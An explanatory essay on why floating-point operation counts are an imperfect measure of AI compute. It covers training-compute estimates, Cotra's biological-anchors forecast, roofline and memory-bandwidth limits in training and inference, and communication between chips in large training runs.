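# Why FLOP are not interchangeable across hardware and neural architectures, and what this means for AI forecasts

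## What a FLOP counts and how forecasts use the count

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers. Computers store these numbers in a form similar to scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent. Training a large language model can take more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers use this total as a standard measure of the computation that went into a model, and regulators use it to decide which models need closer oversight.

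Forecasters also use FLOP counts to predict when advanced AI will arrive. They estimate how many FLOP it would take to train or run such a system, project how many FLOP developers will be able to afford each year, and find the year in which supply reaches the requirement. This calculation treats FLOP as fungible, meaning that any one is interchangeable with any other, as dollars are. Critics dispute this because chips differ in how much of their arithmetic capacity they can use, and neural networks differ in what they achieve with the same number of operations. A forecaster may therefore need an exchange rate between two chips, or two kinds of network, that gives the number of operations on one that achieve as much as a single operation on the other.

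### The unit and the machine

A FLOP total is a number of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The two are easy to confuse, partly because some papers give totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chip makers advertise peak FLOP/s, the highest rate a chip could reach under ideal conditions.

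Developers train AI models on accelerators, chips specialised for this kind of arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Lennart Heim's series of posts *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) divides computing hardware into logic, memory and interconnect. Logic means the arithmetic units, and FLOP/s measures their speed. Memory holds the model and its data, and its capacity is measured in bytes. Interconnect carries data between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, and from one chip to another, at a speed measured in bytes per second. A figure in FLOP/s therefore leaves out both memory capacity and the speed of data transfer. On Nvidia's A100, the chip's own memory delivers about 2 terabytes per second. Nvidia's own link to neighbouring chips carries 600 gigabytes per second and the standard connection carries 64, so data from outside the chip's memory arrive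 roughly three to thirty times more slowly.

### Counting a training run

A short rule gives the training total for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and tokens are the words or word fragments that it processes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out the derivation. In the forward pass, where the network computes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network with N parameters performs about 2N FLOP. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters. It costs twice as much, because the network has to compute how the error depends on each parameter and also how it depends on the signals coming from the layer below. That adds 4N.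 Over D tokens of training text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 per cent higher. The rule tends to give slightly low figures because it leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, which needs more computation as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found a gap of about 6 per cent between the rule and a detailed calculation, and they recommend the rule for most purposes.

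It is also possible to count from the hardware side:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation here means model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that goes into the model's necessary arithmetic. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 per cent for most language-model training. The rest is wasted because moving data takes time and some calculations have to wait for others.

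The main Apertus run took around 6 million GPU-hours, on chips for which *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the successor model, gives a nominal peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The run's FLOP total is about 32 per cent of what those chips could have done at peak in that time, which is its utilisation. The developers also estimate that a realistic run, including overheads, would occupy 4,096 GPUs for about 90 days, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours, which lowers the utilisation to about 21 per cent. The model's arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the second count of hours includes more lost time.

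The two methods usually agree, even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found they differed by at most a factor of two. Disputes over FLOP therefore tend to be about what a given count is worth.

The European Commission (2025) has settled how to count FLOP for legal purposes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers may use either method of counting, but they should be accurate to within 30 per cent and count all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. These rules are defensible for a threshold, which any company must be able to apply. Forecasters have a harder task, because they use the total to predict what a future machine will be able to do.

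### From a count to a date

The standard example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It tries to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution.

Her forecast starts from a requirement estimate: a probability distribution for the FLOP that training would take with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. The main formula is

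training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. H is the number of subjective seconds in an "effective horizon", roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped or hurt. K·P^α is the number of such horizons that training needs. It grows with the parameter count P at a rate set by K and α, which Cotra chose using a mix of learning theory and experiments. Like 6ND, the formula multiplies the FLOP needed to process one unit of experience by the amount of experience.

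Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. That estimate draws on a companion investigation by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software.

Cotra estimated P from F using existing networks, which typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. She assumed between 0.1 and 10 passes per second and chose a ratio of F to P of about 30, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. H was her largest source of uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years. If H is about 30 seconds, a requirement of 10³² FLOP corresponds to roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ horizons, or about one per parameter.

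The neural-network formula covers only some of her six "anchors", the biological comparisons from which she built the distribution. Epoch AI (2022), a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised them with these medians and weights:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The formula, with H from 1 to 10³ seconds | 10³² | 15% |
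| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula, with H from 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The formula, with H from 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

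Cotra considered measuring models by parameter count but preferred computation, counted in FLOP, because it is "more comparable across different model architectures". IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did a great deal of computation with few learned parameters, whereas GShard, a Google network, has very many parameters and uses a small fraction of them at a time. A parameter count would badly misrepresent both, and one can at least count the operations of any program. Cotra's argument supports FLOP as more comparable across designs than parameters, but it leaves open how comparable they are.

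The supply side multiplies three quantities:

supply = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020

The product is effective compute, which is physical FLOP adjusted for how well algorithms use them. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. For this she relied on a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold gain in efficiency in the years after 2012. Heim describes this last factor as how much better a FLOP in a given year is than a 2020 FLOP. Cotra's model therefore already contains an exchange rate between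 the algorithms of different years, and applies it as a smooth trend.

The number of FLOP a dollar buys is proportional to the chip's utilisation, which Heim reports Cotra assumed to be about one third. Carlsmith lists Nvidia's V100 at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $10,000. If such a chip ran at a third of its peak for three years, it would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3 × 10¹⁷ per dollar before electricity costs.

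The price trend also depends on an implicit assumption that FLOP are interchangeable. According to Heim, Cotra sketched how price-performance might improve about 144-fold in roughly 20 years, with a factor of six coming from chip designs specific to deep learning, including lower-precision arithmetic and better links between chips. In the model, lower precision therefore makes FLOP cheaper, assuming that a less precise operation does the same job.

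The forecast date is when the supply of compute reaches the requirement. While all three trends last, and with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, supply doubles 1.3 times a year and grows tenfold in a little over two and a half years. An exchange rate that is wrong by a factor of two therefore moves the date by about nine months, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten moves it by about two and a half years. Once the trends flatten, the same error moves the date much further, and supply never reaches some requirements. Cotra applied this calculation to the whole distribution of requirements and estimated a probability of about 8 per cent for transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

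She spent most of her effort on the requirement and relatively little on the supply trends. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review, reports that she underestimated the growth of effective compute. The structure of her forecast has held up better than its inputs, and *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* builds on the same three core factors.

### What the count leaves out

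Carlsmith acknowledges that FLOP/s are a limited measure because computational power has several dimensions, including the number and type of operations per second, the memory available at different levels of access, and the speed at which information moves from one place to another. If a system cannot store the data it needs or deliver it in time, its arithmetic units sit idle, and Carlsmith recognizes that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. He cites Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation as an example. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A machine with more storage could have run the same simulation with fewer FLOP.

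To isolate a single number, Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough of every other resource to keep its arithmetic units fully used, without significant overheads. He excludes absurdly large amounts, such as enough memory for a giant look-up table that could replace computation. The assumption is sensible for his question, but he warns that it prevents his estimates from showing which concrete computers would match human performance, since real machines have further constraints.

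Cotra's forecast has to get from an ideal FLOP count to what real machines achieve, and it does so only by assuming a utilisation of one third. That figure is reasonable if a transformative model would move about as much data per operation, through memory and between chips, as the training runs of 2020 did. A model that had to move far more data per operation would achieve lower utilisation on the same chips, and the three-factor model has no separate term for that.

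Heim's appendix lists such reservations in what he felt was their order of importance. Utilisation comes first, because peak FLOP/s assumes a perfectly balanced workload, which hardly ever occurs. Communication is second, because arithmetic units stall when data arrive too slowly, and peak FLOP/s does not account for this. Parallelism is third. Ten GPUs of 10 teraFLOP/s each deliver less than 100 teraFLOP/s together, because the work never divides perfectly and the chips spend time exchanging results. Software is fourth, because compilers and libraries have to fit the program to the chip and rarely do so fully. He ranks the number format and the cost of energy and upkeep lower. A FLOP figure means little without its number format, and prices per FLOP usually omit energy and upkeep.

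Finally, the count depends on how an operation is defined. Much AI hardware multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total in a single step, which some authors count as one FLOP and others as two. Heim thought this difference hardly mattered for a trend in which training compute was doubling every six months, though it had mattered in his earlier work on small devices, where he needed error bars narrower than a factor of ten.

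He still considered compute the most measurable input to AI progress, but advised forecasters to multiply peak figures by a realistic utilisation and to watch memory bandwidth more closely. He thought 2021 hardware had a "processing overhang", meaning that chips could perform more operations per second than their memory and links could supply with data. If so, faster memory alone would make a chip more useful without raising its peak FLOP/s.

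The case against fungibility consists of two claims that need different evidence. The first is that FLOP differ in value across hardware, so the same nominal operations get more of a model's work done on one machine than on another. If so, a forecast's error lies mainly in its estimate of the compute supply, because a dollar's worth of peak FLOP/s provides a varying amount of training. The second claim is that FLOP differ in value across neural architectures. Two networks could receive the same number of operations, on the same chips at the same utilisation, and still differ in ability. This affects the compute requirement, which Cotra stated for the designs of 2020, and the efficiency trend used to project that requirement forward. Heim's list is almost entirely about hardware, though he notes elsewhere in the appendix that newer architectures such as EfficientNet reach similar performance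 with less training compute. The two claims overlap because a network's architecture determines how much data a chip must move for each operation.

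## How memory bandwidth decides what an operation is worth

Most AI accelerators keep a model's data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The processor also contains a smaller, faster memory called SRAM. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the HBM on Nvidia's A100 holds 40 to 80 gigabytes, while its SRAM holds only about 20 megabytes but is about ten times as fast, at around 19 terabytes per second. A language model's parameters (weights) take up gigabytes, so the chip has to stream nearly all of them from HBM each time the model runs. The share of the chip's FLOP/s that a program can use depends on how long this streaming takes compared with the arithmetic.

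### The roofline model

Suppose a program performs C operations and moves Q bytes between HBM and the processor. On a chip with a peak of P FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second, the arithmetic takes at least C/P seconds and the transfers take at least Q/B seconds. A good program does both at once, loading the data for the next step while it computes the current one. Its running time is then at best the longer of the two:

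time = max(C / P, Q / B)

Dividing C by this time gives the highest rate the program can reach:

attainable FLOP/s = min(P, (C / Q) × B)

The ratio C/Q is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) proposed this formula and named it after the shape of its graph. As intensity increases, attainable speed rises in proportion until it reaches the chip's peak at an intensity of P/B, called the ridge point, and then stays flat. A program below the ridge point is memory-bound, so more FLOP/s would not speed it up, while a program above it is compute-bound and would not benefit from more bandwidth.

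Williams and colleagues illustrated this with two AMD processors. The Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak FLOP/s of the older Opteron X2 but the same peak memory bandwidth, because both used the same socket. So the ridge point moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. According to the model, a program with an intensity below 1 would gain nothing from the new chip. One of their test programs, which multiplied a mostly empty matrix by a vector, had an intensity of about 0.2. For that program, each peak FLOP/s on the X4 was worth about a quarter as much as one on the X2. For a program with an intensity of 5, the two were worth the same.

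### Training, prefill and decode

Most of a language model's operations come from multiplying matrices of weights by the signals for one or more tokens. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, give the intensity of one such multiplication, for a matrix with m rows and d columns and for L tokens, as

2mdL / (md + dL + mL)

The numerator is the usual two operations per weight for each token. The denominator counts the numbers moved, which are the weights, the inputs and the outputs. The weights cross from memory once however many tokens there are, so processing more tokens together raises the intensity. With 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each, the formula has to be halved to give FLOP per byte. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights the results are:

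| Tokens processed together | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 32 |
| 256 | 228 |
| 8,192 | 1,638 |

Nvidia's H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so its ridge point is about 295 FLOP per byte. This multiplication needs about 345 tokens to reach that point. With a single token, it can use at most 0.3 per cent of the chip's peak.

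Training easily exceeds the threshold because the text already exists and the model can process many tokens in parallel. He, Chen and colleagues (*ForgeTrain*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on H100s with two 4,096-token sequences in each pass, or 8,192 tokens.

Running a trained model has two stages with very different arithmetic intensities. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, so a prompt of several thousand tokens makes good use of the arithmetic units, much as training does. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous one, so the chip has to reload the weights for every token.

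In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues compared two older networks with nearly the same design and FLOP count. BERT-Base processes all its tokens at once, while GPT-2 generates them one after another. On the same Intel processor, with one text at a time, GPT-2 took much longer at every text length they tried. They concluded that a FLOP count alone can be very misleading.

Batching reduces the problem because a server can generate the next token for many users in one pass, so each weight it loads serves all of them. *PAPI* (2025) shows the effect for OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on an A100 with a ridge point of about 161 FLOP per byte. The analysis assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. With eight tokens per user, the weight multiplications were memory-bound for 16 users (128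 tokens) and compute-bound for more than 32 users (256 tokens). At 16 bits per weight, 128 and 256 tokens correspond to roughly 128 and 256 FLOP per byte, which fall on either side of the ridge point, as the formula predicts.

Batching helps attention much less. To generate a token, the model reads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results (keys and values) for all earlier tokens. Each user has a separate cache, so each additional user adds both bytes to read and operations to perform. In the basic design, each cached number takes part in one multiplication and one addition per new token, which comes to 1 FLOP per byte at 16 bits, regardless of the number of users. Newer models let several parts of the attention mechanism share a cache. In Llama 3 8B, four parts share each cache, which raises the figure to about 4 FLOP per byte, still far below any current accelerator's ridge point.

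The caches also grow with the length of the text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the cache of Llama 2 7B takes 2.1 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, which is more than the model supports, it would take 68.7 gigabytes, five times as much as the weights.

In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) increased the batch on an H100 from 1 user to 256, and the output of the 2.7-billion-parameter model OPT-2.7B rose only 34 times, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. They found that the chip had run out of memory bandwidth, and that the attention programs spent more than half of their cycles waiting for data. Other researchers had attributed this kind of plateau to a lack of arithmetic capacity. *SLIM* (2026) reports the same pattern for Mistral-7B, where memory reads averaged close to 80 per cent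 of the available bandwidth while the matrix units ran far below their peak. Both studies used small models with hundreds of users on one chip, which makes the caches unusually important. The *PAPI* analysis shows that the weight multiplications of a larger model can still become compute-bound.

### Two racks with the same bandwidth

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists the specifications of two Nvidia systems, each of which is a rack of 72 linked GPUs. Their peak figures are for FP4, a 4-bit number format. Dividing peak FLOP/s by bandwidth gives the ridge points in the last row:

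| | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s (FP4) | 720 × 10¹⁵ | 1,080 × 10¹⁵ |
| HBM bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| HBM capacity | 13.4 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Ridge point | 1,250 FLOP per byte | 1,875 FLOP per byte |

The GB300 has 50 per cent more FLOP/s and exactly the same bandwidth. Consider decode with a dense model on these racks. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and takes part in two operations per token, so the intensity is 4 FLOP per byte for one user and rises by 4 with each further user, if we ignore the KV caches. The roofline formula then gives these limits:

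| Users | FLOP per byte | GB200 (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | GB300 (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 400 | 230 | 230 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 720 | 922 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 720 | 1,080 |

The GB300's additional FLOP/s make no difference up to about 310 users, and they give their full advantage only from about 470. In small-batch decode the two racks are equally fast even though the GB300's peak is 50 per cent higher, so one FLOP/s of GB300 peak is worth two thirds of one on the GB200. A forecaster who compared the racks by peak FLOP/s would wrongly rate the GB300 50 per cent higher for every task.

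Large models can be memory-bound at much bigger batch sizes than this. Epoch AI's calculation uses Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (32 billion out of a trillion). With many users, their tokens use different parameters, so the rack has to load nearly all 500 gigabytes of weights at each step. The intensity per user is therefore about 30 times lower than for a dense model of the same size.

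Epoch AI assumes prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. On a GB200 rack, prefill for a single user takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic and 0.9 milliseconds of data movement. Each additional user adds about another millisecond of arithmetic and hardly any data movement, so prefill is compute-bound. To decode the answers, the rack must load the weights a thousand times, which takes 868 milliseconds, and read the caches, which takes about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic takes between 0.3 and 0.5 milliseconds per user. With 200 users, the rack needs about 970 milliseconds to move data and at most 100 for arithmetic. Because the two overlap, faster arithmetic would not make decoding faster.

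Operators can still find a use for idle arithmetic units. While a rack decodes one batch, it can start processing the next batch's prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. In Epoch AI's model, a GB200 rack that does this takes 1.5 milliseconds per user for arithmetic, and 869 milliseconds plus 0.5 per user for data movement. The rack becomes compute-bound above roughly 870 users. If all the arithmetic ran 50 per cent faster, that threshold would double to about 1,740 users and the rack's maximum output would rise by half, but its output below 870 users would stay the same. The GB300 also has 54 per cent more HBM capacity, which leaves room for more users' caches. Its advantage over the GB200 therefore depends on how many users the operator can gather and how long each is willing to wait.

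### Why real chips fall short of the roofline

The roofline gives an upper limit, and measured speeds can be well below it. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed decode for one user on four Nvidia GPUs. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B, the L4 (300 gigabytes per second of bandwidth) reached 81 per cent of the speed its bandwidth allows. The H100 has eleven times the bandwidth but reached only 27 per cent of its own limit, so it generated tokens about four times as fast. The H100 used around 0.1 per cent of its peak FLOP/s, compared with the one third that Cotra assumed for training.

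Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the host computer takes to launch the many small programs that make up each pass. This overhead is about the same for every chip, so it matters most on the fastest chips. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of programs once and replayed it, which removes most of the launching. The H100 became 26 per cent faster and the L4 only 3 per cent. These results support the explanation, but it is incomplete, because the H100 still reached only about a third of its limit.

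How much a chip gains from moving fewer bytes also depends on the software. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 should cut memory traffic to about a quarter. Chen tried three software packages that do this on the L4. All three reduced the nominal size of the weights by about the same amount, but the time per token fell from 62 milliseconds to 59 with one, 45 with another and 17 with the best.

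Epoch AI found a similar gap on large servers. It fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, and estimated that the chips achieved 65 per cent of their peak FLOP/s and 30 per cent of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes delays in communication between chips. If both figures applied to a GB200 rack, its effective ridge point would be about 2,700 FLOP per byte instead of 1,250. Calculating the ridge point from specifications therefore probably understates how much of a server's work is memory-bound.

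### More operations in less time

When memory traffic determines the running time, a program that moves fewer bytes can be faster even if it performs more operations. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is an example. Attention compares every token in a text with the others, so N tokens produce an N × N table of scores. Standard software wrote this table to HBM, then read it back to convert the scores into proportions, a step called softmax. It wrote the result to HBM and read that back to combine the information from the different tokens.

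FlashAttention divides the table into blocks that fit into SRAM and carries out all the steps on one block before moving to the next. Softmax needs a total for each complete row, so the program keeps a running maximum and a running total for each row and rescales its earlier results as new blocks come in. The backward pass in training uses the table again, and FlashAttention recomputes it from the inputs instead of storing it. The output is mathematically the same as that of standard attention.

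Dao and colleagues compared the two methods on an A100 with the attention layers of GPT-2 medium:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (10⁹ FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (ms) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention performed 13 per cent more operations and finished in less than a fifth of the time. Many earlier attempts to speed up attention approximated the result to reduce the number of operations, but Dao and colleagues point out that many of them ran no faster. The experiment also shows why it matters which operations a forecaster counts. If every operation the chip performed is counted, FlashAttention uses more compute for the same result. Model FLOP utilisation leaves out the recomputation, so the faster program scores higher.

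Model designers also add operations to save time on memory reads. Kimi K2.6 stores its KV cache in compressed form and, during decode, computes attention directly on the compressed data. Epoch AI estimates that this takes three to four times as many attention operations per token as a conventional design of the same shape. Reading fewer bytes saves far more time than the extra operations take. Speculative decoding uses operations on guesses that may be wrong, and Epoch AI estimates that it triples decode output at a given batch size.

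In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) had already measured how poorly operation counts predict running time in training. They timed one layer of the language model BERT-large on Nvidia's V100 and grouped its operations into three types. Two of these types are normalisation, which includes softmax and rescales a set of numbers by their total or their spread, and element-wise operations, such as adding a constant, which treat each number separately.

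| Type of operation | Share of FLOP | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisation | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element-wise | 0.03% | 13.5% |

On average, an operation in normalisation took about 250 times as long as one in a matrix multiplication, and an element-wise operation took more than 700 times as long. Both do very little arithmetic on each number they load. The time spent on these operations also limits how much faster arithmetic can help. Doubling the speed of matrix multiplication with the same memory would have made the layer 1.44 times as fast, and even infinitely fast matrix multiplication would have made it only 2.6 times as fast.

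AI software has improved a great deal since the V100 came out in 2017, partly because developers adopted FlashAttention and similar techniques, but the imbalance persists. In 2026, He and colleagues profiled the training of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on H100s. Matrix multiplication took 55.9 per cent of the chips' computing time, and attention, which used an optimised program of the FlashAttention type, took 16.6 per cent. Element-wise work, in which they included normalisation and weight updates, took another 24.4 per cent.

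Their categories differ from those of Ivanov and colleagues, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend. The model was also very small by current standards. Larger models have larger matrices with higher intensity, and the 8-billion-parameter model in the same study reached 51 per cent utilisation, compared with 46 per cent for the small one. Memory traffic therefore takes up a substantial minority of training time, which a forecaster can reasonably include in an average utilisation figure. Utilisation in decode can be hundreds of times lower, so no single average would cover both.

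Some operations would take longer than others even if memory were infinitely fast, because processors can compute fewer of them per clock cycle. In *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (Mickeler, Lion and colleagues, 2026), softmax made up 0.56 per cent of the operations but 22 per cent of the running time when GPT-2 processed a text of 8,192 tokens on an H100. The 22 per cent is inflated because the experiment used unoptimised attention so that each step could be timed separately. But softmax also requires exponentials, and each of the H100's processing cores can compute only 16 of these per clock cycle, compared with 4,096 of the multiply-and-add steps used in matrix multiplication.

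### The memory wall and the growth of total bandwidth

Chip makers have increased arithmetic speed much faster than memory speed for decades, a trend engineers call the memory wall. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years, the peak FLOP/s of server hardware rose 60,000-fold (3.0x every two years), while the bandwidth of its main memory rose 100-fold (1.6x every two years) and interconnect bandwidth rose 30-fold (1.4x every two years). The main memory is DRAM, the type of memory that HBM is made of. The typical ridge point therefore rose about 600-fold, and a program that was compute-bound at the start of the period could be heavily memory-bound by the end.

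That factor somewhat overstates how much harder it has become to keep the arithmetic units busy. Gholami and colleagues note that moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone allowed a more than tenfold increase in compute. Shorter numbers also use fewer bytes, so the same bandwidth delivers more of them.

The total memory bandwidth of AI chips can grow quickly despite the memory wall, because it rises with every chip sold as well as with improvements in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total grew 4.1-fold per year. Gholami and colleagues' figure for memory bandwidth, which describes how hardware improves from one generation to the next, works out at only about 1.26-fold per year.

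Total bandwidth can grow rapidly while the balance between compute and memory gets worse, as happened with the two Nvidia racks. Epoch AI counts about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. The GB200 racks have a combined bandwidth of 15.6 million terabytes per second. Adding the GB300 racks raises this by 78 per cent to 27.6 million, although bandwidth per rack did not improve. The combined FP4 peak rises by 117 per cent, so the fleet's average ridge point goes up from 1,250 to about 1,520 FLOP per byte.

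Whether the memory wall is still growing depends on whether total compute has grown faster than total bandwidth over the same years. Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity has grown 3.4-fold per year, more slowly than bandwidth, which has grown 4.1-fold. On these figures, the world's stock of AI chips has been gaining bandwidth relative to compute, so its average ridge point has been falling by about 17 per cent per year.

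The mix of chips must have changed, because adding more chips of the same kind raises both totals in the same proportion. For example, Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but larger and faster memory. Epoch AI estimates that the H200's share of the two models' combined shipments rose from about 5 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. The GB300 has the opposite effect, at least when operations are counted in FP4.

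The recent narrowing may not last, and the evidence for it has gaps. Epoch AI estimates that total bandwidth grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. Its total counts chips shipped, some of which may never run, and leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras, whose chips rely on SRAM. The growth rate of compute also depends on the number format used to count operations.

### One copy or many

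How memory affects a forecast of what it takes to run an AI depends on how many copies run together. Cotra's central estimate describes a model with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 150 terabytes. A GB200 rack's HBM holds 13.4 terabytes, so storing one set of weights would take 12 racks, even though one rack has enough peak FLOP/s to run 72 copies in real time. A single copy running on those 12 racks would use about 0.1 per cent of their peak FLOP/s.

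The 12 racks have enough arithmetic capacity for about 860 copies. If all the copies used the same weights, generated their tokens in step and performed two operations per parameter in each pass, like a dense language model, the intensity would be more than 3,400 FLOP per byte, well above the ridge point. The FLOP count would then be a reasonable guide to the hardware needed, except that it leaves out the memory traffic for each copy's cache. A requirement in FLOP/s is therefore fairly accurate for a large population of identical AIs but can be wrong by a factor of several hundred for a single one. In either case, the 12 racks would have to exchange intermediate results on every pass, over links much slower than HBM.

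## How links between chips limit large training runs

A single chip would take far too long to finish a large training run. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which would take one H100 about 3,200 years at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak. The model would not fit in the chip's memory either, since 405 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* contrasts the original transformer of 2017, which trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, with Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months.

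Developers could also use fewer chips for longer, but runs rarely last more than six months because the hardware and software would be out of date by the end. Larger runs have therefore mostly needed larger clusters, and chips that share a run have to keep exchanging results.

### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, the backward pass computes a gradient (how the error changes with each parameter), and the software uses it to adjust the parameters. Developers can divide this work among chips in four ways, and usually combine several.

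In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups must sum their gradients before any of them can update its parameters. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter at every step, almost regardless of how many copies there are.

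Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across chips. Each chip computes part of a multiplication. The chips must combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, so they communicate more often than under any other method.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different set of layers. The chips pass on only the signals between layers, which is little data, but the later chips sit idle until the first signals reach them. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With S stages and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

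idle share = (S − 1) / (S − 1 + m)

Chips in an eight-stage pipeline are idle 88 per cent of the time with one microbatch and 18 per cent with 32. However, smaller microbatches lower the arithmetic intensity, because a chip has to reload its weights for each one. Newer schedules can remove the idle time, but they need at least 2S − 1 microbatches for S stages.

Layers in mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of parameters called experts. Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips, so a token's signals may have to travel to another chip at almost every layer. Using several experts per token adds traffic, and DeepSeek designed its V3 model to limit this traffic.

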